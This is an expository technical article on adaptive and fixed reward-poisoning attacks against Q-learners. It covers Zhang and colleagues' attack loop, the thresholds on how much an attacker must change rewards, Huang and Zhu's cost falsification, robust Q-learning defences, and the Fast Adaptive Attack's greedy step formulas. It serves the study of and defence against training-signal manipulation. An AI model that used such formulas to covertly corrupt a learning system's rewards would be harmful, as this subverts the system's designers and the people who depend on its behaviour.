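# Adaptive online reward poisoning of Q-learning and of unknown reinforcement learners

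## Q-learning, false rewards and the attacker's goal

Reward poisoning is an attack that alters the rewards a machine-learning system learns from. In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. An attacker who alters these numbers during training can change what the learner ends up doing without touching its code or the world it acts in. Researchers have studied the attack mostly through theorems and simulations on small problems. The attacker can fix the false rewards in advance, as most early work on reinforcement learners assumed, or read the learner's current estimates before choosing each one, which can be much faster.

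Researchers study this attack because some systems get their rewards from strangers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, cite recommender systems, which use clicks, purchases or time spent on a page as the reward, and chatbots that learn from the sentiment or length of a conversation. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot compliments users. A friendly user thanks it, which the system converts into a positive reward, while a hostile user feigns anger to produce a negative one. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews so that a shopping platform learns to promote his product. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, describe an attacker who forges the GPS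 signal of a drone whose reward depends on its distance from a destination.

Zhang and colleagues give all of these as reasons for studying the problem, and none is a record of an actual attack. The nearest thing to a real case is Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. They mention it in one sentence and do not show that the users worked through a reward signal, so it is better treated as an analogy.

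Some related attacks corrupt the learner's actions, the environment's dynamics or a stored data set. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists several of these. Other attacks don't interfere with training and instead mislead the trained policy through its observations.

### The learner and its table

The standard model of the learner's environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each move. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action the learner takes there. A policy assigns an action to every state. Many of these processes run in episodes, in which the learner moves from a starting state until it reaches an end state, then starts again.

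A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a chain of five states, labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and G from left to right. In each of the first four, the learner can go left or right, but it stays put if it goes left in state 1, where there is a wall. Every move gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching G, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

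The true value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. On the chain, these values can be calculated backwards from the goal. Each move right gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1, so going right from state 4 is worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71 from state 3, −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.539 from state 2, and −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.539 = 0.385 from state 1. Going left also has a value, since the learner can turn round afterwards. For instance, bumping into the wall gives a reward of −0.1 and leaves the learner in state 1, so it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247.

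| State | True value of going left | True value of going right | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (beside the wall) | 0.2466 | 0.3851 | 0.1385 |
| 2 | 0.2466 | 0.5390 | 0.2924 |
| 3 | 0.3851 | 0.7100 | 0.3249 |
| 4 (beside the goal) | 0.5390 | 0.9000 | 0.3610 |

These figures apply the 0.1 step penalty to the final move as well, so arrival gives a net reward of 0.9. This interpretation reproduces the numbers Zhang and colleagues report for the chain. The best policy is to go right everywhere. The last column shows the action gap, which is the value of the best action minus the value of the other. The gap is smallest in state 1, because a bump wastes one step, while moving away from the goal in any other state wastes two.

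A Q-learner starts without any of these numbers. It keeps a Q-table, with one entry for each state and action, and each entry, a Q-value, is its current estimate of the true value. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues every entry starts at zero. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then computes the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between what the step has just indicated and what the table held before:

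temporal-difference error = r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest Q-value in the new state, or zero if the episode has ended. The learner moves its estimate by a fraction α of this error, the learning rate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (temporal-difference error)

Every other entry stays the same. Huang and Zhu write the rule in this form, except that their learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. They also give the usual condition for the table to settle, which is that α shrinks over time, slowly enough that the learning rates add up to infinity but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. If the learner also keeps trying every action in every state forever, the table converges to the true values. Zhang and colleagues assume a shrinking α of this kind in their limit theorems but keep it fixed at 0.9 in their simulations.

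The learner follows the ε-greedy rule so that it keeps trying every action. In each state, it takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. The random draw can also pick the highest-valued action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1 the learner takes the lower-valued one on 5% of visits.

### What one false reward does

Suppose now that an attacker changes r to r + δ before the learner receives it. The temporal-difference error rises by δ, the learner moves by a fraction α of the error, and so the entry ends up higher by exactly αδ than it would have been:

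Q(s, a) + α · (r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)) = the honest result + αδ

Nothing else in the table changes on that step. To leave an entry x higher than the true reward would have left it, the attacker adds x/α to the reward. The same shift therefore takes an addition nine times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.9.

For example, suppose a learner on the chain has an all-zero table and α = 0.9, and bumps into the wall in state 1. With the true reward, its entry for "left" becomes 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0) = −0.09. The entry for "right" is still zero, so the learner would favour going right on its next visit. If the attacker adds δ = 0.5 to the reward, the entry for "left" becomes 0.36, which is higher by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the learner favours going left into the wall.

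The false value then spreads through the learner's own update rule. If the learner later steps left from state 2 into state 1, its update uses the highest Q-value in state 1, which is now 0.36. The entry for going left from state 2 becomes 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36) = 0.20, whereas honest rewards would have made it −0.09. An attacker must account for this because changing the estimates in one state also alters those in the states that lead to it.

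The effect of that single false reward also wears off if the attacker does nothing more. Suppose the learner keeps bumping into the wall and receives the true reward of −0.1 each time. Its estimate for the bump falls from 0.36 to 0.24, 0.13, 0.02 and then −0.07, so after four true rewards "right" has the higher estimate again. An attacker who wants a lasting change therefore has to keep altering rewards for as long as the learner keeps learning.

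### The attack loop

Zhang and colleagues set the attacker between the environment and the learner. One round of their loop runs as follows.

1. The learner is in state s with its current Q-table and picks action a by the ε-greedy rule.
2. The environment moves to s′ and generates the true reward r.
3. The attacker observes s, a, s′, r and the whole Q-table, and chooses a change δ.
4. The learner receives s′ and the altered reward r + δ, and updates its entry for s and a.
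5. If the episode has ended, the environment puts the learner back at a starting state; otherwise the next round begins from s′.

The attacker can change the reward but not the states, actions or transitions, and it can affect the Q-table only through the learner's own update. On each step, the change δ must lie between −Δ and Δ. In this framework, an attack is a rule that maps the five things observed in step 3 to a value of δ within that range.

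The false reward comes after the action, so it can change the learner's choice in that state only on a later visit. An attacker who wants to change behaviour in some state has to wait until the learner goes there or use rewards elsewhere to draw it in.

The attacker's goal is a target policy, which gives a set of acceptable actions for each state. The attacker does not care about states where every action is acceptable; the remaining states are the target states. Zhang and colleagues expect the target states to be a small fraction of all states in many applications.

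The attack succeeds when, in every target state, the highest Q-value among the acceptable actions is strictly greater than the highest among the rest. A tie therefore fails, so the all-zero Q-table at the start of training does not meet the condition in any state where the attacker prefers some actions to others. The condition must hold in all target states at once, including those the learner has not visited for a long time. It does not restrict exploration, so a learner whose Q-table meets it will still occasionally take an unacceptable action at random.

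On the chain, the target policy goes left in state 1, into the wall, and right in states 2, 3 and 4. All four are target states. A learner that follows this policy from state 1 receives −0.1 per step forever, a discounted sum of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1, whereas the best policy would give it 0.385. The target differs from the best policy only in state 1, so the attacker has to reverse one comparison between actions, the one with the smallest gap in the table.

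The obstacle is the distance from the starting state to the wall. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of exploration on the chain starts every episode in state 4, next to the goal. Once a learner has found that the goal lies to the right, it usually finishes in one move and reaches the wall only through a run of random steps to the left.

### Three ways to count the cost

Papers on reward poisoning measure attacks in different ways, and a result in one measure can be of little use for judging an attack by another. Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each reward change to Δ and minimise the disagreement count J, the expected number of steps on which the learner's Q-table does not yet meet the success condition. They call an attack feasible if J stays finite over an endless run, which requires the table to settle on the target for good. Whether any attack is feasible depends on Δ. The total amount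 of change doesn't count, so an attacker may alter every reward the learner receives without penalty, provided each change is within Δ.

Other papers use the total change to the rewards as their main measure. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) add up the absolute size of every change over the whole run and separately count how many rewards the attacker altered. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the same sum to decide whether an environment is open to attack. They define an environment as attackable if the total can grow more slowly than the number of episodes while the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

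A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. At each step, a learner presses either button X, which gives a reward of 0.5, or button Y, which gives 1, and the episode ends. Its Q-values have converged to these rewards, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. An attacker wants the learner to prefer X during a run of 100,000 steps and considers three plans. The first subtracts 0.8 from every reward for Y. The second subtracts 8 from the first reward for Y and 0.8 from each later one. The third leaves Y's rewards unchanged and adds 0.8 to every reward for X.

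| Plan | Largest single change | Steps until the table favours X (J) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady penalty on Y | 0.8 | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| Large first penalty on Y | 8 | about 1 | about 4,000 |
| Steady bonus on X | 0.8 | about 200 | about 76,000 |

With the steady penalty, each press of Y moves its entry a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.2, so the entry falls below 0.5 after ten presses. The large first penalty lowers the entry from 1 to 0.2 in one press, since 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The second plan is ten times better than the first when measured by J, but ten times worse when measured by the largest change.

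The bonus's largest single change to a reward is as modest as the steady penalty's, but the bonus works slowly and its changes add up to a large total. It is slow because the learner at first values X less than the other button and presses it on only 5% of steps, so ten presses take about 200 steps. The total is large because once the learner prefers X, it presses X on 95% of steps and collects the bonus each time. Rangi and colleagues give this as the reason for leaving target actions alone. An attacker who alters the reward of the action the learner ends up taking must do so on nearly every step, so the total change grows in proportion to the length of the run. Their paper and several earlier ones alter rewards only for non-target actions.

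The total penalty keeps growing with the length of the run, because this learner always presses Y on 5% of steps. Many learning algorithms explore less over time. For learners whose shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, Rangi and colleagues prove that the total penalty can grow at about the same rate if the size of the false rewards is unlimited.

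J also differs from a plain count of wrong actions. Under the steady penalty, J stops growing after about 11 steps, but the learner goes on to press Y about 5,000 times by random draw. Rakhsha and colleagues include such actions in their cost, which adds the size of the reward change on each step to a fixed amount if the learner's action was off target, then averages over all steps. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separately measure the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions, the total change and the largest single change. They note that no attack need be best on all three, since a bigger budget can bring the actions closer to the target. They therefore define the best attack only for given limits on the total change and the largest single change.

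### What the attack depends on, and what the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if δ depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and adaptive if δ also depends on the learner's progress, such as its current Q-table.

A non-adaptive attack gives the learner an ordinary Markov decision process with false rewards. The convergence result for Q-learning still applies, so the Q-table converges to the values that are correct for those rewards. Huang and Zhu prove this for bounded changes. They call such attacks stealthy because the same action in the same state always brings the same false cost, which makes the tampering hard to detect.

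On the chain, an attacker could add 0.15 to the reward for every bump into the wall. Each bump then gives a reward of 0.05, so staying at the wall for ever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, more than the 0.385 for going right. A bonus of 0.2 would be too large. Staying at the wall would be worth 1, and going left from state 2 to reach it would be worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, more than the 0.539 for going right. The learner would then turn left in state 2 as well, which the target policy forbids.

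An adaptive attacker can read the two Q-values for state 1 after each bump and add only as much reward as it takes to keep the value of "left" higher, adding nothing if it already is. The same bump may then earn different rewards at different times in training. The reward function is no longer fixed, so the standard convergence proof does not apply.

A white-box attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, while a black-box attacker lacks knowledge of one or both. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' attack loop is white-box and knows everything except how future random draws will fall. This attacker would hardly need to see the Q-table, because the update itself is not random and anyone who knows the initial table, the learning rates and the rewards delivered so far can recompute every entry. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment or the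 learner and observes only states, actions and rewards. Xu and Singh's attacker has the same limits and also lacks the memory to learn from past observations.

The two distinctions are easy to confuse, partly because the names can be misleading. Xu and Singh call their method the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in the sense above because it subtracts a penalty that depends only on how far the learner's action is from the target action. The term "black-box" is also used inconsistently. Yanchao Sun and colleagues published a poisoning attack on deep reinforcement learners in 2020. Rakhsha and colleagues described it as black-box, but Xu and Singh objected that it requires knowledge of the learning algorithm.

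## What a size limit on the false rewards allows

An attacker with no limit can write any value into the Q-table, because adding x/α to one reward raises one entry by x. Most attackers would face some limit, since a star rating cannot exceed five and a very large false reward is easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. They prove that every attack fails in the long run if Δ is below a certain value, and that a fixed false reward function is enough for the attack to succeed if Δ is above a second, larger value. On the five-state chain, these two values are 0.0069 and 0.132.

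### How far an attack can push a Q-value

An attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ cannot, in the long run, push a Q-value more than Δ/(1 − γ) from its true value. This holds even if the attacker reads the Q-table before each change and chooses the change by any rule. The changes can shift the discounted sum of rewards after an action by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the limit is 10Δ, so changing each reward by at most 0.005 can shift a Q-value by at most 0.05.

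In their proof, Zhang and colleagues compare the learner with two imaginary copies, because under an adaptive attack the Q-table may never settle to a limit that could be compared with the true values. All three start with the same table, use the same learning rates and pass through the same states and actions. On every step the learner receives r + δ, the upper copy r + Δ and the lower copy r − Δ.

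Write Q⁺ for the upper copy's table, and suppose that at some step no entry of the learner's table is higher than the same entry of Q⁺. The next update gives:

learner: (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, ·))

upper copy: (1 − α) · Q⁺(s, a) + α · (r + Δ + γ · max Q⁺(s′, ·))

The learner's old entry is no higher than the upper copy's, δ is no more than Δ, and the learner's best value in the next state is no higher than the copy's. Since α is at most 1, neither weight is negative, so the learner's new entry is also no higher than the copy's. The tables start out equal, so by induction the learner's entries never rise above the upper copy's. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that they never fall below the lower copy's.

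Unlike the learner, each copy has a fixed reward function, so the standard convergence theorem applies to it. The copies do not choose their own actions, but Q-learning converges whoever picks the actions, as long as every action keeps being taken. Their tables settle Δ/(1 − γ) above and below the true values, and the learner's table has to stay between them.

The proof assumes the two usual conditions for Q-learning, that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the learning rates shrink in the standard way. The simulations break the second condition by fixing α at 0.9. The bound still holds on the chain because moves there are deterministic, so there is no randomness for a shrinking rate to average out, and the copies converge anyway.

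The theorem gives no estimate of how long the learner's table takes to enter the band, and the attacker may control the learner for a long time before then. The table may also keep changing inside the band, because an adaptive attacker can push an entry up for a while, then down, and repeat this forever.

Zhang and colleagues call the bound tight because an attacker can reach it by adding Δ to every reward or subtracting it. This is true when the process never ends, but on the chain the changes to the rewards stop at the goal. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward lowers the value of going right from state 4 by 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.7, while the bound would allow a shift of 2.

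### Two thresholds below which the learner is safe

To reverse the learner's preference between two actions, an attacker can raise the value of the worse one and lower the value of the better one. Each can move by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so together they close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If even the smallest gap between a best and a second-best action is larger than that, the learner ends up with the best policy in every state. Solving for Δ gives the strong threshold:

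Δ₁ = (1 − γ) · (smallest action gap in any state) / 2

The attacker has a harder task than spoiling one state, because the target policy must win everywhere. Take each state's shortfall to be the value of the best action minus the value of the best acceptable action, which is zero where the two coincide. The attack fails if the largest shortfall is too big to close, which gives the weak threshold:

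Δ₂ = (1 − γ) · (largest shortfall in any state) / 2

Below Δ₂ the attacker can't enforce the target policy for good, but the learner may not settle on the best policy either.

On the chain, the smallest action gap, 0.1385 in state 1, is also the largest shortfall. Both thresholds are therefore 0.1 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.0069, about a fourteenth of the penalty for one step.

The two thresholds differ for other targets. Suppose the attacker wanted the learner to go left in state 4, beside the goal, where the gap is 0.361. The strong threshold would stay at 0.0069, but the weak one would rise to 0.1 × 0.361 / 2 = 0.018. With a limit of 0.01, the theorem would rule out this attacker's success but would not guarantee that the learner goes right in state 1.

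### A fixed false reward that succeeds

When Δ is large enough, the attacker can choose a final Q-table for the learner and work out which rewards lead to it. The construction has three steps.

1. Start from the true values. In each target state, raise the value of every acceptable action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the value of every other action by the same amount. Leave the remaining states alone.
2. Solve the Bellman equation backwards. This equation sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus γ times the expected best value in the next state, so the reward that produces a given value is that value minus γ times the expected best value in the next state.
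3. On every step, replace the true reward for the learner's action with this one.

For Δ = 0.2 on the chain, the shift is 0.2 / 1.9 = 0.105. Bumping into the wall in state 1 should be worth 0.247 + 0.105 = 0.352. A bump leaves the learner in state 1, where the best value is now 0.352, so the false reward is 0.352 − 0.9 × 0.352 = 0.035. The true reward is −0.1, so the attacker adds 0.135. Going right from state 1 should be worth 0.385 − 0.105 = 0.280 and leads to state 2, where the best value is now 0.644. The false reward for going right is 0.280 − 0.9 × 0.644 = −0.300, so the attacker subtracts 0.200.

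| State and action | True value | Value the attacker wants | False reward | Change δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left (target) | 0.247 | 0.352 | 0.035 | +0.135 |
| 1, right | 0.385 | 0.280 | −0.300 | −0.200 |
| 2, left | 0.247 | 0.141 | −0.175 | −0.075 |
| 2, right (target) | 0.539 | 0.644 | −0.089 | +0.011 |
| 3, left | 0.385 | 0.280 | −0.300 | −0.200 |
| 3, right (target) | 0.710 | 0.815 | −0.089 | +0.011 |
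| 4, left | 0.539 | 0.434 | −0.300 | −0.200 |
| 4, right (target) | 0.900 | 1.005 | 1.005 | +0.105 |

These false rewards are fixed, so the learner's Q-table converges to the values in the third column. In state 1, left has a higher value than right (0.352 against 0.280), and in every other state right has the higher value. The construction sets all eight values together, so it avoids the side effect in state 2 that too large a bonus on the bump alone would cause.

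No change exceeds the limit, here or in general. The change to a reward equals the shift in that action's value minus γ times the expected shift in the best value of the next state. Both shifts are at most Δ/(1 + γ) in size, so the change is at most (1 + γ) · Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ. The change reaches the limit when the attacker lowers the value of an action that leads to a state whose best value it has raised, as in the three rows with −0.200.

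Raising one action and lowering the other closes the gap between them by 2Δ/(1 + γ). The attack succeeds if this exceeds the largest shortfall, which gives the third threshold:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) · (largest shortfall in any target state) / 2

On the chain, Δ₃ is 1.9 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.132. When Δ is above Δ₃, the desired table meets the success condition with a margin, so a learner whose table gets close enough to it stays on target, and the disagreement count J is finite. J can still be large. In 1,000 simulated runs with Δ = 0.2, the learner's table disagreed with the target on an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps.

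This is a white-box attack, since the attacker needs the transition probabilities, the true rewards and the discount factor. However, it does not use the learner's Q-table, and the false rewards do not depend on α or ε. It alters every reward on the chain, including those in states where the learner would have done what the attacker wants anyway.

### Between the thresholds

The formulas for Δ₂ and Δ₃ contain the same shortfall, so their ratio is always (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the two theorems therefore leave most of the interesting range undecided. On the chain, neither theorem determines what happens for limits between 0.0069 and 0.132.

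The chain is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose some attack, adaptive or not, makes the Q-table agree with the target from some step onwards. Left then always has the highest value in state 1, so each bump moves that value, Q, towards −0.1 + δ + 0.9Q. Even if the attacker adds the full Δ every time, Q can't stay above (Δ − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 10Δ − 1.

The value of going right from state 1 depends on the four rewards on the way to the goal. The attacker can take at most Δ off each of them, so the value can fall from 0.385 to no less than 0.385 − (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)Δ = 0.385 − 3.439Δ. Going left can keep a value at least as high as going right only if 10Δ − 1 is at least 0.385 − 3.439Δ, so Δ must be at least 0.103.

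A fixed attack also makes the learner converge to the target if it adds slightly more than 0.103 to the reward for the bump and subtracts the same amount from every other reward. Changing only the reward for the bump would take more than 0.1385, so changing all the rewards reduces the size of the change needed by about a quarter.

| Limit Δ on the chain | What an attacker can achieve in the long run |
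|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | Nothing: the learner ends up with the best policy, by the strong threshold |
| 0.0069 to 0.103 | No lasting success, by the calculation above |
| 0.103 to 0.132 | Success with a suitable fixed attack, though raising and lowering every value by Δ/(1 + γ) is not enough |
| Above 0.132 | Success with that construction |

On the chain, reading the Q-table therefore speeds up the attack but does not lower the limit the attacker needs. The calculation assumes that the target policy specifies one action in every state and that transitions are deterministic, so it does not carry over to every environment.

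It also bears on one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations. They ran attacks with Δ = 0.1, found disagreement counts far below the run's 100,000 steps, and concluded that attacks remain feasible below the theoretical thresholds. But 0.1 is just under 0.103, so on the chain the table must eventually slip back. The low counts from a finite run are compatible with this, and so are weaker evidence than they look, because a learner that prefers going right in states 2 to 4 can go thousands of steps without visiting state 1, and its entries for that state don't change in the meantime.

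### The smallest change that works

A year earlier, Huang and Zhu looked for the smallest fixed falsification that teaches the learner the target policy, rather than asking what an attacker can do within a given limit. They work with costs instead of rewards, so a falsely low cost acts as a bonus.

Under their condition, the learner converges to the target policy if and only if, in every state, taking any non-target action once and then following the target policy has a higher false cost than following the target policy from the start. To check this, the attacker first computes the target policy's false cost from each state. The calculation that gave 0.103 on the chain applies the same test. If the attacker measures the size of a falsification by the sum of squared changes, finding the smallest one that passes is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

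The condition also implies that an attacker with no size limit can teach any policy. It can choose any costs for the target actions, then set the cost of every other action one unit above the break-even point.

Huang and Zhu also define a robust region, a ball around the true costs in which the attacker must fail. They show that if the false costs differ from the true ones by some amount, the learned Q-values differ from the true ones by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. To change the policy, the attacker must move the Q-table at least as far as the nearest table that favours the target. The false costs must therefore lie at least (1 − γ) times that distance from the true ones, which is the radius of the ball.

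If distance is measured by the largest single change, the radius equals Δ₂. To reach the nearest table that favours the target, the two competing values move to their midpoint, each by half the shortfall. Multiplying that distance by 1 − γ gives the formula above. Huang and Zhu proved the limit only for fixed falsifications, and the later theorem extends it to attackers who change the false rewards as the learner progresses.

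Huang and Zhu's worked example is an imaginary hydroelectric reservoir whose water level is full, medium or low. At each step the learner opens or shuts the valve to the turbine. Shutting it when the reservoir is full has a cost of 30, since the water may overflow. Opening it has a cost of −5 when the reservoir is full and −10 at the medium level. Negative costs represent income from electricity. The discount factor is 0.8. Huang and Zhu chose the costs and the transition probabilities themselves.

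The best policy opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. The attacker wants the learner to shut it at the full level too. At that level, the Q-value is about −26.6 for opening the valve and 8.7 for shutting it, a gap of 35.3. Half the gap is 17.66, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a radius of 3.532, so an attacker who can change a cost by no more than 3.5 will fail.

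The radius of 3.532 is a guarantee for the defender, and the attacker needs a much larger change to succeed. A full reservoir stays full while the valve is shut, which costs 30 on every step. If the attacker lowers that cost by Δ, the total over the five steps is 5 × (30 − Δ). If the attacker also raises every other cost by Δ, the total for the best policy rises from −26.6 to −26.6 + 5Δ. The two totals are equal at Δ = 17.66, five times the radius.

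In the same example, falsifying the cost at the medium level can change what the learner does at the low level, because its estimates for one state feed into those for others, so the tampering may not be in the state where the behavior changes. Huang and Zhu also consider an attacker who wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full and open at both other levels. This attacker can succeed by falsifying costs only in the full state, whatever the true costs are elsewhere. If the cost of being full is high enough, the learner will keep the valve open at the lower levels to avoid it, and the attacker then only has to make the cost of opening the valve at the full level even higher.

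*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020), a later chapter, extends the analysis to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy. The attacker can therefore distort the estimates but not the behaviour. The learner spreads each error over the states it visited earlier, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how far back. It estimates costs with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers instead of a table.

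Huang and Zhu prove that false costs move the fitted estimates by at most the size of the falsification divided by 1 − γ, where size is measured with more weight on states that the learner visits more often. The bound does not contain λ, so the worst-case guarantee is the same for every λ. They conclude that the choice of λ has no effect on robustness, but the actual damage could still differ between values of λ.

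Huang and Zhu tested this on a row of 20 states in which each step goes left or right with equal probability. The cost rose from 1 at the ends to 10 in the middle, the discount factor was 0.9, and the learner fitted a quadratic curve to a run of 100,000 steps. When the attacker raised the cost in the last state from 1 to 20, the estimates went wrong across the whole row, because the learner fitted a single curve to all 20 states. They also tried 100 random falsifications, and the resulting errors agreed with the bound.

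### Large changes that leave the policy alone

The thresholds measure how much an attacker needs to change the rewards if it chooses the changes well. A larger change does not necessarily have a larger effect. Potential-based reward shaping, for example, can change rewards by very large amounts without affecting the best policy. Designers use it to speed up learning, and Zhang and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper with showing that it can do so while preserving the best policy.

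The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted bonus for entering a state cancels the deduction for leaving it. If the end state has a potential of zero, the discounted sum of the added rewards is −Φ of the starting state. This sum does not depend on the action the learner takes there, so the values of all actions in that state shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

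If states 1 to 4 of the chain have a potential of 10 and the goal has a potential of 0, the reward for every move that doesn't reach the goal changes by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the reward for the move into the goal changes by −10. All eight Q-values fall by 10, so the gaps between actions stay the same, and a learner that explores forever still ends up going right. The largest reward change, 10, is 50 times the largest in the attack with Δ = 0.2, which does send the learner into the wall.

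A much smaller change can completely overturn the policy if it favours some actions over others. Adding 0.25 to every reward on the chain does this by turning the step penalty of −0.1 into a gain of 0.15. Wandering forever is then worth 0.15 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5, while entering the goal from state 4 is worth 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, so the learner avoids the goal.

### Rewards that resist tampering

Zhang and colleagues advise designers to choose rewards that leave large gaps between the best action and the others, since every threshold grows with the gaps. Multiplying all rewards by ten would do this, but it helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. Large gaps also don't protect against an attacker who can alter a few rewards by any amount. For this case, Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that the values learned by plain Q-learning can end up arbitrarily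 far from the true ones. In their example, one action gives a reward of d and the other −d. An attacker who replaces 1% of these rewards can reverse the learner's preference with rewards of the opposite sign that are a little more than 99 times as large. Their method stores past rewards for each state and action, pulls the extreme ones in to a cutoff, and averages them. With more data, the error shrinks to a level proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction. Their learner receives a fresh sample for every state and action at each step, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers the same kind of corruption for a learner that updates entries as it visits them. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, let the attacker falsify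 the observed next state too and have the learner collect a batch of data before each update. They prove that when only rewards are false, no method could improve on how the error depends on the corrupted fraction. All of these guarantees require most of the rewards to be true, so they don't cover an attacker who shifts every reward slightly, as in the fixed attack on the chain.

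## The Fast Adaptive Attack: steering by the learner's Q-table

Zhang and colleagues also designed the Fast Adaptive Attack, which reads the Q-table before choosing each false reward. With Δ = 1, it reduced the disagreement count on the chain to about 30, compared with about 9,430 for the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2. Most of the reduction comes from controlling where the learner goes. The attacker first makes left look better in every state, which leads the learner to the wall, and then makes right look better again in states 2, 3 and 4.

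The attack combines a rule for the size of each false reward (the greedy step), a temporary policy that leads the learner to a chosen state (navigation), and an order for handling the target states.

### The greedy step

At any moment the attacker has a wanted action for the learner's current state, and the greedy step gives that action the highest Q-value with the smallest change that will do it. The attacker first works out what the learner would store if it received the true reward:

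honest value = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, ·))

A change of δ adds αδ to this. If the learner has just taken the wanted action, the attacker lifts the stored value to slightly above the best rival. If the learner has taken some other action, the attacker pushes the stored value to slightly below the wanted action. With η for the small margin, the two cases are:

wanted action taken: δ = (best rival's Q-value + η − honest value) / α, or zero if this is negative

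other action taken: δ = (wanted action's Q-value − η − honest value) / α, or zero if this is positive

Where the attacker accepts several actions, it uses the highest Q-value among them in the second case.

Suppose the learner is in state 1 of the chain, beside the wall, with Q(left) = −0.09, Q(right) = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.9. The attacker wants Q(left) to exceed Q(right) by a margin of 0.01. The learner goes left, hits the wall and stays in state 1, where the best Q-value is 0.2. Without the attack, the update would set Q(left) to 0.1 × (−0.09) + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.063. The attacker wants it to be 0.21, which is 0.147 higher, so it adds 0.147 / 0.9 = 0.163 to the reward.

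At a learning rate of 0.1, the same bump needs a reward change about 17 times as large. The honest value is now −0.073, because a slow learner hardly moves from its old estimate of −0.09. The attacker has to raise the value by 0.283 instead of 0.147, and each unit of added reward raises it by only 0.1, so the change must be 0.283 / 0.1 = 2.83.

Now suppose the learner goes right from state 1 instead, with the learning rate back at 0.9, and the best Q-value in state 2 is 0.5. Without the attack, the update would set the Q-value for right to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.335. The attacker wants it to be −0.10, which is 0.01 below the −0.09 for left, so it subtracts (0.335 + 0.10) / 0.9 = 0.483 from the reward.

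The published formula has the wrong sign in this second case. It adds the margin to the wanted action's Q-value instead of subtracting it, so the learner would store −0.08 for right. That is still higher than −0.09, and the learner would go right again on its next visit. Zhang and colleagues explain in their appendix that the unwanted action must end up strictly below the wanted ones, so the printed sign is a slip. The same slip appears in the first author's dissertation, *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021). Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, study the same problem with a helpful teacher in place of the attacker, and their rule for demoting an action subtracts the margin.

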